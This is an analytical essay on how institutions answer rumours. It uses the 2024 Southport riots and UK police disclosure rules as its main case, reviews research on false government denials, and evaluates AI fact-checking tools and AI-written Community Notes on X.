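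At 4.43 p.m. the force emailed the headquarters of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, to propose a joint press conference. At about 9.30 p.m. it sent a draft statement that included the religion. Local prosecutors then came to police headquarters and argued with Kennedy for about 90 minutes over the paragraph that mentioned it, and she took the paragraph out. At 11.30 p.m. the CPS's national press team emailed to say it was happy for the force to include the religion, but Kennedy and her colleagues were already downstairs preparing for the press conference, and none of them saw the message. She announced the charges at about midnight without mentioning religion.

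Stephen Parkinson, the Director of Public Prosecutions, gave MPs a different account of the argument in *Process and guidance around publication of prosecution information* (2025). He said that local prosecutors disagreed with the police, but that nobody suggested naming the religion would prejudice the trial, and that the decision belonged to the police alone. Kennedy accepted that the final decision was hers, but told the committee that the local prosecutor had objected because of the effect on the criminal justice process. In both accounts, CPS headquarters had no objection. The police never announced the suspect's religion.

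The public did not learn until Thursday that the suspect was Axel Rudakubana. He first appeared that day in a youth court, where the law automatically bans identifying a defendant under 18. When the case moved to the Crown Court, the CPS asked the judge to keep his name secret for six more days while officials arranged protection for the family. The judge refused, partly because secrecy had the disadvantage of "allowing others to spread misinformation, in a vacuum".

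### The fair-trial case and its critics

The main legal limit on what police could say was the Contempt of Court Act 1981. From an arrest until the case ends, anyone who publishes material that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to the proceedings may be in contempt, whatever their intent. The rule binds police forces and government departments as well as newspapers. As Parkinson points out, only a court can determine whether a statement broke it, so officials have to judge the risk in real time.

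The CPS advised against releasing several facts about Rudakubana: a previous conviction, an attempt to visit his former school a week before the murders, and his referrals to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme. It later gave the same advice about the circumstances in which police had found the poison ricin and an al-Qaeda manual at his home. Parkinson gives two reasons. The trial judge might have ruled that some of this background was too unfair to put before a jury, and that ruling would have meant little if jurors had already read about that background in the news. The defence could also have argued that publicity had turned potential jurors against Rudakubana. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, but until then prosecutors had to prepare for a full trial.

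Critics replied that contempt law had helped to cause the disorder. They argued that by limiting what authorities could say about the suspect's ethnicity and immigration status, it helped create a vacuum that false claims filled, according to the *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025) by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales. Kennedy said the agreement between police, prosecutors and the media on releasing information was 19 years old and took no account of services such as Telegram. In its report on the disorder, the police inspectorate told forces to "fill the information void with the truth", according to Rowe's *Report on police response to summer riots*. In an earlier case, the disappearance of Nicola Bulley in Lancashire in 2023, the police's refusal to brief reporters off the record fuelled a wave of misinformation,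 according to Press Gazette's *New police media journalists guidance aims to rest post-Leveson culture of suspicion*.

The critics have the stronger case on facts that no jury would need to weigh. Parkinson himself puts Rudakubana's age, birthplace, home and religion in that group and says police could release them without CPS approval. The police were therefore free to publish his religion, the fact most relevant to an attack on a mosque, but did not because of caution and a missed email. The prosecutors have a much stronger case for withholding the conviction, the ricin and the manual. Releasing those facts could have endangered the trial, and news of an al-Qaeda manual seems unlikely to have calmed anyone.

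### What police may say now

In August 2025, interim guidance encouraged police forces to consider disclosing suspects' ethnicity and nationality when they are charged in high-profile or sensitive cases, according to the College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025). Disclosure at that stage would have been too late in Southport, where the suspect was charged about 60 hours after the murders and 28 hours after the attack on the mosque. Diana Johnson, then policing minister, agreed that disinformation could still spread between arrest and charge, according to BBC News' *Police told they can reveal suspects' ethnicity in high-profile cases*.

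The College of Policing's full guidance, *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*, followed in February 2026. Under it, police may consider releasing a suspect's nationality and ethnicity on arrest in such cases, and should confirm them on charge. One of the grounds for doing so is misinformation that is raising community tension. The table applies the rules for an arrest to the claims that spread after Southport.

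| Claim about the suspect | What police may release on arrest |
|---|---|
| His name | Only in exceptional circumstances, for a legitimate policing purpose such as a threat to life |
| He is foreign | Nationality and ethnicity, in high-profile or sensitive cases |
| He is an asylum seeker | Nothing unless the Home Office decides to confirm his immigration status |
| He is Muslim | Religion is not on the list, but a senior officer may release additional facts after consulting prosecutors |

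A force facing the same rumour today could say more on the first day. But it would still need a special decision to release the suspect's name or the fact that Kennedy argued over for 90 minutes. Only the Home Office could answer the claim about asylum, so it would need someone on duty at night who can check a record.

The Law Commission has recommended a larger change, which would apply the strict rule on publication from charge instead of from arrest. Before charge, a person would be in contempt only if they intended to interfere with justice, so an officer who released a fact in good faith to calm a town would be at much less risk of contempt. The commission considers a suspect's name, age, nationality and ethnicity generally unlikely to cause serious prejudice. But it declined to list any fact as always safe, because immigration status, for example, could matter a great deal in a trial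 for immigration offences. It also rejected a new defence for statements made in the interests of public safety.

If a police force announces a suspect's nationality only when the answer will calm people, the public will soon learn to read its silence as a sign that the answer would not calm them. A force can avoid this by releasing the same facts in every comparable case, but then it must sometimes confirm a fact that people will use to stir up hostility. Press Gazette notes that police had already disclosed early details of a suspect's nationality and ethnicity after a man stabbed people on a train in Cambridgeshire in autumn 2025.

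### Would a faster correction have prevented the riots?

When an MP at the Home Affairs Committee asked Kennedy whether sharing more on the Monday might have stopped the disorder from escalating, she said she could not answer. The committee's report, *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), concluded that the lack of published information had left a vacuum in which misinformation grew, but that it was impossible to determine whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder.

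Police had already corrected much of the story before the crowd reached the mosque. Anyone following the news on Tuesday evening could have known that the suspect came from Cardiff and that the name was false. The people who attacked the mosque may not have seen those statements, believed them, or cared. More facts might have helped with people who had missed or doubted the earlier statements, but only if the new facts reached and persuaded them. They would have made no difference to people who did not care.

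The disorder also continued after Rudakubana's name became public on Thursday 1 August. There was trouble in Liverpool that Saturday, and during the riots crowds attacked hotels housing asylum seekers, although the suspect was born in Wales. This counts against the idea that the missing name kept people on the streets. An earlier announcement might still have worked, because by Thursday the riots had a momentum that they lacked on Monday night.

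Other causes also contributed. The inspectorate judged that the causes were complex and that the speed and volume of online content added to the spread, according to About Manchester's *Police ill equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*. The committee found that several forces were unprepared for the level of violence, according to BBC News' *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*. The same rumour might have done less damage if officers in Southport had expected a riot instead of a vigil. Nobody can separate these influences with only one case and no comparable town that received the facts sooner. A calm week after a future attack would also be weak evidence that early disclosure works.

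### When the denial turns out to be false

In late 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about an illness resembling SARS. Officials reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and he signed a police document saying that his comments were not factual. He died of COVID-19 in early February 2020, and the government later declared him a martyr.

*When "Fake News" Becomes Real* (Wang and Huang, 2021) uses this case to introduce a survey experiment on how such reversals affect a government's credibility. Big Think's *Study* describes the design. Chinese participants read about a rumoured change to car registration rules. One group saw only the rumour, a second also saw the government deny it, and a third learned that the government had denied the rumour before it proved true. All three groups then rated how much they believed the rumour and the denial, and the second and third also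 rated the government's handling of car registration.

People who saw the denial believed the rumour less than people who had seen only the rumour. A third group was also told that the rumour had proved true. In that group, belief in the rumour rose, belief in the denial fell, and satisfaction with the government was slightly lower.

Three weeks later, the researchers showed a new rumour and its denial to the people who had learned of the false denial and to a new group who had not. Those who knew of the false denial were much less likely to believe the new one and were less satisfied with the government. Wang and Huang conclude that a false denial damages a government's credibility beyond the rumour it concerned. An official who dismisses genuine footage as AI-generated risks the same damage.

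The result on satisfaction is harder to interpret than the result on belief, because every group that learned the rumour was true also learned that the government had denied it. Some people may therefore have been unhappy about the new car rules themselves rather than the denial. Another weakness is that the follow-up compared returning participants with newcomers, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

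Wang and Huang suggest that the similarity between the two denials also matters. A false denial about car registration may do less harm to trust in a later statement about vaccines. They also think the experience was memorable because China has few independent journalists and fact-checkers to expose false denials. In a country where the press exposes one every month, another might change opinions less, perhaps because people already discount official denials.

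The experiment also does not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. It seems plausible that a ministry that denies a rumour in good faith, then corrects itself within an hour of discovering its error, would keep more trust than one that waits for a newspaper to expose the error, but Wang and Huang did not test this.

Even a true denial may not restore trust. In Huang's earlier study of rumours about the Chinese government, rebuttals often lowered belief in the rumours without restoring trust. Huang adds that the rumours reduced support for the regime, and that rebuttals strong enough to repair the damage are hard to find. He also reports that people from different social and political backgrounds were similarly susceptible to rumours with little evidence behind them. The study's participants were better educated than Chinese internet users in general. According to its *Online Appendix*,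 only about 3% to 4% of participants in each of its two experiments had a junior high school education, compared with 36% of internet users.

Together, the two studies suggest that a true denial makes people believe a rumour less, but may still leave them thinking worse of the government than they did before hearing the rumour. They also suggest that people believe a false denial for a short time, but are then less likely to believe the government's next denial, even if it is true.

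### How sure an institution should be

Suppose an institution thinks a rumour is probably false, and can either deny it now or wait until it has checked. Let *p* be the probability that the rumour is false, *G* the benefit of denying a false rumour early, and *L* the loss from denying a true one. Denying now is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

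If a false denial does nine times as much harm as an early true one does good, the institution should be more than 90% sure that the rumour is false before denying it. If the harm is a hundred times greater, it should be more than 99% sure. Nobody has measured these ratios, but they will differ greatly between rumours, and so will the certainty required, which is why one deadline cannot suit every claim.

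Merseyside Police had the suspect in custody and could establish who he was, so they ran almost no risk of error in saying that the name online was wrong, and waiting would have gained them very little accuracy. At half past nine, the water company is in a much worse position. The burst main makes poison unlikely, and its engineers may be 95% sure that the water is safe. But if they say it is safe and are wrong, people will drink unsafe water, so 95% is not high enough. An AI checker doesn't remove this problem, because it can also give a wrong answer with high confidence in those early hours.

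An institution can usually do better than a full denial or silence, the only two options in the formula. It can publish the facts it has established and say which questions remain open. The water company's eleven o'clock statement did this for household taps, and the company could have done the same for the whole supply at half past nine, before it had any test results.

Kennedy did something similar on the Monday evening in Southport. She knew the suspect had moved from Cardiff but not where he was born, so she said only that he was originally from Cardiff. When she learned more, the force could add to its statement without retracting anything. If she had guessed his birthplace wrong, people spreading the false name could have pointed to a real police error.

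An institution also has to keep what it doesn't know apart from what it can't say. If police claim not to know something that they are withholding for the sake of a trial, the trial will expose them, and they will have made a false denial of their own. On the Tuesday, Merseyside Police might have said:

> The 17-year-old we have arrested was born in Cardiff. The name circulating online is false. We hold other information that we cannot publish now, because doing so could damage a future trial. We have not established the motive for the attack. We will give another update at 6 p.m.

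Unlike the other sentences, the denial of the false name can help identify the real suspect. If social media users then guess the correct name, the force cannot deny it, and its silence will look like confirmation. This is a good reason for the College of Policing's rule that officers asked to confirm a named person's arrest should answer, "we neither confirm nor deny". An exception makes sense when a false name is putting people in danger, as it was in Southport, but a force that often makes exceptions will end up identifying suspects by elimination.

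The evidence for this middle course is indirect. Kan and colleagues' results suggest that police benefit from naming the exact error even when they can't supply the correct information, and Wang and Huang's results give a reason not to claim more than one knows. But admitting uncertainty may also encourage speculation, and some readers will take "we cannot publish" as proof of a cover-up. Partial facts can also leave part of a rumor uncorrected. The statement that the suspect was born in Cardiff contradicted the story that he had arrived by boat, but it didn't address his religion, and the crowd went to a mosque.

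The choice of facts should therefore depend on what people are threatening to do. In *Managing information disorder*, the College of Policing advises forces to weigh a false claim's reach, speed and any call to action, then decide whether to treat it as a critical incident, correct it, ask a platform to act, or keep watching. It warns them against amplifying falsehoods and accepts that many need no reply. For major incidents, it suggests putting communications and intelligence staff together, so that the people writing the statement know which rumours are drawing crowds and where those crowds are going.

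Police and prosecutors can settle much of the rest before an incident. If those in Merseyside had agreed in advance that the police would normally decide whether to release a suspect's religion, Kennedy could have spent those 90 minutes on other work. They would also have needed the phone number of one person with the authority to answer for the prosecutors, so that permission didn't arrive by email half an hour before a press conference.

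## What AI can speed up in an official response

To answer a rumour, an institution has to notice it, decide whether to reply, establish the facts, draft a correction, get approval, publish, and reach the people who saw the rumour. AI can shorten some of these steps. But they mostly run one after another, so an institution that cuts drafting from twenty minutes to two responds only eighteen minutes sooner, and if approval takes three hours, most of the delay remains.

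India is a useful case because its government has described who does most of this work. Telangana Today reports how the new Quick Response Teams are meant to operate, and says the power, agriculture and commerce departments have already formed theirs. The Press Information Bureau's (PIB) *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains how its fact-check unit works, and News On AIR's *Fact Check Unit in PIB mitigates fake news related to govt* (2026) describes how state broadcasters pass on the results. The table compares these arrangements with work AI systems can now do, whether or not India uses them.

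| Step | Who does it in India | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the claim | Each ministry's social media team, and members of the public who write to PIB | Scan posts in many languages and group those that make the same claim |
| Decide whether to reply | The social media team, which passes doubtful content to the Quick Response Team | Measure how fast a post is spreading |
| Establish the facts | The Quick Response Team, and PIB after asking the ministry concerned | Search published records and find earlier copies of a picture |
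| Draft | PIB and the ministries | Write and translate a first version |
| Get approval | A senior authority, in sensitive or fast-spreading cases | Compare the draft with the evidence |
| Publish | PIB and the ministries, on their own accounts | Adapt one statement to several platforms |
| Reach people who saw the claim | State television and radio, as well as social media | Answer questions from individuals |

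None of the three accounts mentions AI. PIB automatically acknowledges every query, and its staff use reverse image search and video analysis to spot old footage in a false context. Some of that software may contain AI, but PIB doesn't name any. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that India's government has also approved 13 AI projects for detecting deepfakes, including one for cloned voices in real time. Funding these projects doesn't show that any response team uses the detectors.

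### Finding the claim

AI may save the most time in finding posts, because software can scan them all night and in languages that nobody on duty speaks. India's August target doesn't count the time this step takes.

There can be far more messages than people can read. On 1 August 2026, Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center monitored 108,910 messages and picked out 8,026 that needed verification, according to Khaosod English's *DE Warns of Fake “Thai Sang Ngan” Facebook Page* (2026). At five minutes each, one person would need about 670 hours to check those 8,026. Many were presumably versions of the same few rumours, so software that groups them would help a team a great deal.

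Claim matching automatically links a new post to a claim that someone has already checked. The software typically turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then finds the closest match among earlier fact-checks. A person or a large language model (an AI system, trained on text, that can search, summarise evidence and write replies) then decides whether the two claims are the same.

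India's figures suggest how much repetition claim-matching software might handle. PIB received 279,118 queries from 2 April 2020 to 31 August 2026, or about 119 a day, according to its *Yearly Fact Checks*. Of these, 80,409 (29%) concerned the central government, and the rest were outside the unit's remit. PIB published about 3,200 fact-checks over roughly the same period, one for every 25 queries it could act on. It notes that one fact-check can answer several queries, but its totals don't separate repeated questions from those that never led to a fact-check. Claim matching could therefore answer at most 24 of every 25 queries within the unit's remit, and probably fewer.

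Software could also filter out the queries about other bodies in seconds. But a small staff can sort 119 messages a day by hand, so this would save little time except in a crisis, when thousands might arrive at once.

A match shows only that two claims are similar. If the water company had correctly denied a poisoning rumour last year, claim matching would find that denial as soon as the new post appeared, but publishing it again without testing the water would be reckless.

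ThePrint's *Maharashtra govt floats tender for fact check unit* describes a 2025 tender in which the Indian state sought a dashboard that would send alerts about false content in English, Hindi, Marathi and several other languages, and use AI to forecast which topics people were likely to misrepresent. Officials also wanted it to sort posts into categories such as "insulting" and "obscene", which have nothing to do with whether a post is true. The tender describes what officials hoped to buy and is not evidence that such a system works.

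Poland's FakeHunter pairs AI detection with human fact-checkers, according to Policy Options (2025). In *AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios*, a July 2026 policy memo, Oh, Kolla and colleagues write that state and local emergency managers in the United States lack dedicated tools or funding to monitor AI-generated falsehoods in real time. They recommend using AI to detect sudden spikes in dangerous stories and accounts that behave like bots. They advise against relying on AI to judge whether a single picture or video is genuine, because they consider current detectors unreliable.

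### CIPHER and the people who check its alerts

Canada's CIPHER is a monitoring tool built to find foreign influence campaigns. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reports a $100,000 grant to develop it for civil society organisations. Pro-democracy groups had said they urgently needed such a tool but lacked the expertise to build one, according to the University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain*.

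BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism* describes a system that uses language models to analyse large amounts of online text for new narratives and signs that someone is coordinating them. The system then tracks how each narrative changes and produces an assessment for a person to review.

That review matters because misleading stories often contain something true. The Calgary Journal (2026) reported, for example, that CIPHER flagged a Russian outlet's story that Alberta was moving towards independence. Separatists in the province had held events and reportedly met US officials, but no process of separation was under way in February 2026. A person had to decide which part of the story was wrong. A story's origin in Russian state media is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false.

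Marcus Kolga, who runs the Canadian monitoring group DisinfoWatch, estimates that an analysis that used to take him half a day to a day takes "a few hours" with CIPHER, which he calls "scarily accurate", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe*. This is one user's impression, and he is not independent, since he advises on the system, reviews its output and has published a report with the company. He was also explaining whole campaigns, which is a different task from a ministry's, and even the shorter time would miss a two-hour target.

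CIPHER's founders turned it into a company in October 2025. By June 2026, they were exploring pilot projects with government and commercial organisations but would not say which ones or how far the talks had gone. Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist whose laboratory is building a similar system, told BetaKit that he was wary of giving one technology the authority to settle what is true, because people choose the settings that shape its results.

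### Deciding whether to reply

Software can count reposts and estimate how many people will see a rumour in the next few hours. It can also flag posts that may call for violence or give dangerous medical advice. A person still has to decide whether a reply would do more good than harm, especially when few people have seen the claim.

India's rules require a Quick Response Team to refer a case to a senior authority if it involves high virality, significant public interest, a sensitive policy, possible public harm, legal implications, a coordinated campaign or more than one ministry. Senior review makes sense in these cases because a false denial would do the most damage, but delay also does the most harm in them. A team could meet the two-hour target for dozens of minor rumours while a serious one is still waiting for a senior official's review.

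AI could help by spotting fast-spreading rumours early and sending an official a short summary with the evidence attached. A ministry that wants to answer a rumour at midnight still needs someone on call with the authority to approve the reply.

### Facts that only the institution holds

To check a claim, PIB staff first search government websites, press releases and official social media accounts, then ask the ministry concerned. AI can shorten the search, perhaps to seconds, but the ministry may take as long to answer as it does now.

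A case from July 2026 shows why PIB needs the second stage. A media report claimed that India's IT ministry had told other ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic. PIB dismissed the report as fake, according to webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026). Searching the public web could not have settled the matter, because a ministry can send such an instruction without publishing it.

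An AI system with access to the ministry's files could confirm the report by finding the instruction. Failing to find it would not prove the report false, because someone might have given the instruction in a meeting or by telephone. An official who knows what the ministry decided would still have to vouch for the denial.

Some facts, such as whether an official notice is genuine, are easier to look up. PIB's published fact-checks include fake notifications and fabricated letters, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *PIB fact-check unit crosses 2,900 verifications to curb misinformation* (2026). If a register listed every genuine notice by reference number, software could tell almost immediately that a circulating notice was not on it, though the benefit would come as much from the register as from the AI.

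Most automated fact-checkers rely on information that anyone can find online. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes the usual process, in which a language model picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, judges each claim true, false or unverifiable, and writes an explanation. The paper's own system, also called CAAFC, splits a claim into smaller ones, then looks for dated evidence from original sources such as official statements, which professional fact-checkers also prefer to news reports.

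Suppose someone gives such a system the water rumour at half past nine. It can confirm from residents' photographs that the water is brown. It can't find out about the burst main, because the company hasn't announced it, so the right verdict on the poisoning claim is "unverifiable". The engineers have known about the burst since six, so phoning them would help more than any improvement in search.

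Eldifrawi and colleagues tested CAAFC on four sets of claims and conversations, including 500 real-world claims from a collection called AVeriTeC. They report that it outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 on several of these sets. The tests measured how often its verdicts agreed with existing labels, but not how much time it would save an official or whether its explanations would change anyone's mind.

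For 57 AVeriTeC claims, three language models using newly retrieved evidence all gave the same verdict, which differed from the dataset's label. Eldifrawi and colleagues attributed such conflicts to outdated or incomplete evidence behind the labels, and ran their tests both with and without these claims. One of these claims was that the US Surgeon General had "previously said" masks did not protect the public from coronavirus. According to the new evidence, the Surgeon General had discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020, and officials later reversed this guidance. All three models judged the claim false. But a reversal doesn't change what someone said earlier, so the original label, "true", looks more accurate. A health ministry that has changed its advice should expect this kind of mistake, and could embarrass itself by calling an accurate account of its old advice false.

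### Drafting and approval

Once staff have the facts, AI can shorten drafting more than any other part of the work. A language model can turn the engineers' notes into a full statement, a short reply and translations into several languages in about a minute.

The water company's eleven o'clock statement is about a hundred words long. A practised press officer could write it in fifteen minutes, so AI would save perhaps that much of the two hours. AI would save more time in a country with many languages, where finding translators at short notice may take longer than writing the original.

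A speaker of the target language should still read each translation, because "We found no toxin in samples from three pumping stations" could easily become "the water is safe", which the company does not yet know. A model can make the same mistake when it shortens a statement to fit under a post.

AI can also link each sentence of a draft to the test result or log entry that supports it and mark any sentence without support. This would let a senior engineer check the draft faster. But a longer and more polished draft may take more time to approve, particularly if the approver suspects that the model has added details that aren't in the records.

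Other delays come from disagreement. In Southport, police and prosecutors argued for 90 minutes over one paragraph of a statement the police had already written. A better drafting tool would not have helped, because they disagreed about what the public should know. Someone also has to take responsibility if a statement is wrong or damages a trial, and an institution cannot pass that responsibility to software.

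### Answering people who ask

Officials can't see a rumour in a private WhatsApp group or post a reply under it. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, launched a chatbot for this problem on 28 January 2025. Anyone can use WhatsApp or the government's fact-checking site, Sebenarnya.my, to ask the Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant (Aifa) about a message, according to Bernama's *Sebenarnya.my Chatbot AIFA Launched To Combat Fake News* (2025).

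Aifa draws its answers from official sources, including Sebenarnya.my, as Najib explains in *Combating scams and disinformation*. These sources serve as *curated evidence*, a vetted collection of facts or fact-checks that an AI system uses instead of searching the open web. Aifa works in Malay, English, Chinese and Tamil, and suggests credible sources when it has no answer. People can forward its replies to the group where they saw the rumour, which a ministry's own posts may never reach.

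But Aifa can only repeat what officials have already established. When a rumour is an hour old and no ministry has answered it, Aifa has nothing to retrieve, so it can't speed up the first official answer. Once that answer exists, Aifa can repeat it quickly, but only to people who doubt a message enough to ask about it, and they may forward it to others.

The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025) reports that Aifa received 57,782 queries in about its first month, an average of 2,140 a day. That is about 18 times PIB's daily average, though some people were probably just trying out a new chatbot. The count measures use, but not how many answers were correct or how many users decided not to forward a false message. Najib, a member of a party in Malaysia's governing coalition, welcomed Aifa but accepted that its effectiveness would be hard to assess without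 a clear way to measure the spread of disinformation.

The MCMC said it would keep adding sources to make Aifa's answers more accurate (Malaysiakini, *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy*), and it was still promoting the chatbot in June 2026 (Jikur, *AIFA*). A journalist quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists* (2025) warned that a government could program such a chatbot to repeat its own narrative or call fair criticism fake. More official sources would fill gaps in the chatbot's answers, but they would not resolve that objection.

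Official backing doesn't guarantee accuracy either. MyGOV, a separate Malaysian government chatbot, still got some answers wrong when it returned in August 2026, almost a year after the original shut down (Wong, 2026). The two chatbots do different jobs, so MyGOV's mistakes are weak evidence of how often Aifa is wrong.

### What the saved time is worth

A faster draft benefits the public only if more people see the facts before they believe, share or act on the rumour. To give a sense of scale, the table applies the earlier approximation for reposts to a statement on the water company's own account, again assuming that one in twenty later viewers sees the statement and that those who see it repost the rumour 46% less.

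| When the company replies | Calculation | Fall in lifetime reposts |
|---|---|---|
| After 16 hours | 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.46 | 0.5% |
| After 2 hours | 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.46 | 2.0% |
| Instantly | 1.00 × 0.05 × 0.46 | 2.3% |
| After 2 hours, with twice the reach | 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.46 | 3.9% |

If a company already replies within two hours, replying instantly would add only 0.3 percentage points, while doubling the statement's reach would add almost two. But if the company usually finds rumours the next morning, monitoring software that lets it reply within two hours could make its statement about four times as effective. Changing the invented one-in-twenty figure would not alter these ratios.

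Reach may depend more on agreements with broadcasters and platforms than on AI. India's state broadcaster, which works in many languages, regularly carries PIB's fact-checks on television and radio. Oh and colleagues propose that US agencies digitally sign their emergency messages and that platforms show the signed messages prominently to people in the affected area. Agencies would have to arrange this before an emergency.

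Outcomes other than reposts also matter, and a few minutes can make a big difference when people are about to drink contaminated water or a crowd is walking towards a mosque.

A ministry could find out where AI would help by timing each step of its response to every rumour. PIB's totals cover queries and fact-checks but not times, so they don't show whether its staff spend most of a two-hour window searching, writing or waiting for a ministry to call back.

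## Tests of AI-written corrections

A language model can draft a correction in about a minute, but the draft is little help if it is wrong or readers reject it. The largest live test of AI drafts is on X, where AI systems have proposed Community Notes since September 2025. Human contributors rate these notes like any others. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. The notes are closer to independent fact-checks than to official corrections, because no public body issues them.

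### One AI writer on 1,597 posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report on an AI note writer they ran from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. For each post, the model Grok-4-fast searched the web and X. They instructed it to find sources from across the political spectrum, and details about the author and the audience's reactions, which can reveal that a post is a joke. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether to write a note. It declined for 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to see them as misleading, and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. Software checked each note's length and links, and whether its wording sounded like opinion.

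A ministry's drafting tool would also need to be able to decline for lack of evidence. In the first hours of a rumour, it should probably do so more than 6.9% of the time.

The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, although only 814 posts had both AI and human notes. Altogether, 42,521 people gave the notes 108,169 ratings.

Of the human-written notes, 18.0% went public, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. But people could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while the AI system had to wait for users to flag it. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The typical human note also received more ratings than the typical AI note (51 versus 22), and X's formula keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

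To get round this problem, Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Among politically neutral raters, human notes averaged about 0.79 and AI notes scored about 0.10 higher. The AI notes' lead was almost the same among left-leaning raters. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as better rated across the political spectrum, which is true of the averages, but the lead among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01.

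Some people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2%. Readers seem to find the AI notes about as acceptable as human ones, and perhaps slightly more so.

The AI notes received better ratings than human notes on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which the system had no special tools to detect. Such a system may therefore help a health ministry answer an old vaccine myth more than it would help a police force answer a new fake video.

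### Why another study found a large AI lead

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) analysed seven months of X's public data for the R Street Institute, a think tank, and found that AI-written notes went public at twice the rate of human-written ones. Purnell uses the results to argue against European-style platform regulation, but readers can check the figures against X's data.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
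|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2025 to January 2026 | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| AI notes | 1,614 from one system | 31,464 from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332 on the same set of posts | 392,451 on any post |
| AI notes that went public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes that went public | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Most of the contradiction probably comes from the choice of posts. Human contributors can write about any post, but a note on a post that few people see may never collect enough ratings to go public. AI systems can write only about posts that users have flagged. In Li and Bakker's study, human notes on flagged posts went public about twice as often as human notes in general. That difference may come from the posts rather than the skill of the writers.

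Purnell also found that, among notes on which raters had reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were successful. This comparison excludes notes that too few people rated, but the AI and human notes were still on different posts. Among political notes, 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes went public, but this difference is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Both studies found that AI systems write unnecessary notes. In Purnell's data, raters who marked an AI note "not helpful" gave its being unnecessary as a reason 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note accurately stated that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. Li and Bakker's system sometimes treated jokes and satire as factual claims, despite its instructions to look for signs of humour.

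An unnecessary note on X mostly wastes the raters' time, but a ministry that corrected a joke would look foolish and spread the joke further.

### The AI writer that X built

X owns the busiest AI note writer. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe its performance over four weeks in June 2026. They work on Community Notes and are assessing their own product, though they have released its code.

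X's widest feed of flagged posts contained 682,889 posts during those weeks. A model trained on earlier notes picked out 116,649 that seemed likely to earn a public note. Other models drafted notes for 76,787 of these, but filters passed drafts for only 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. About 1 in 80 of the posts with drafted notes ended up with a public note.

A response team could copy one of the filters, which compares a screenshot of the post with screenshots of the sources the draft cites. If the draft says that a video is old footage, the source has to show exactly the same footage. This is slower than accepting any plausible link, but it tests the claim that matters most when old pictures circulate during an emergency.

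During the four weeks, X's system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that went public, while using only 22% of the ratings. It is efficient partly because it withdraws weak notes. The system checks ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail, so many poor notes disappear before raters can formally reject them. If the AI accounts in Purnell's study did the same, their success rate among notes with a verdict would overstate the quality of their notes.

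AI notes appear to have added to human notes rather than replaced them. Of the posts with a public note in June, 42% had no human note and 30% had no AI note. In Purnell's data, people wrote roughly as many notes in early 2026 as they had the previous autumn. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes made public each day rose by 86.0% in the year after X admitted AI writers. But in November 2025 X began publishing some notes with fewer ratings, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

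### Where the hours go

When X's system and another writer both proposed notes on a post, X's system was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Having to wait for users slows it down. Half of the posts in the widest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived, although a tenth arrived within nine minutes of being posted.

Once an AI system has written a note, people still have to rate it. Among notes that received a verdict, Purnell found that rating took a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. Within two hours, 12.7% of these AI notes had a verdict, compared with 16.3% of the human ones.

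A public note takes about nine hours to appear after a post, with three hours spent waiting for a flag and six waiting for ratings. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different sets of posts, but it is shorter than the 14 to 18 hours that earlier studies found. Still, a typical post has collected more than half of its reposts after nine hours. Faster writing would now help only a little, because most of the remaining delay is in flagging and rating.

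A ministry can avoid both waits by looking for rumours itself and publishing corrections without a vote. But its corrections would then lack the approval of people who usually disagree with each other, which may be the main reason readers on both sides accept a note.

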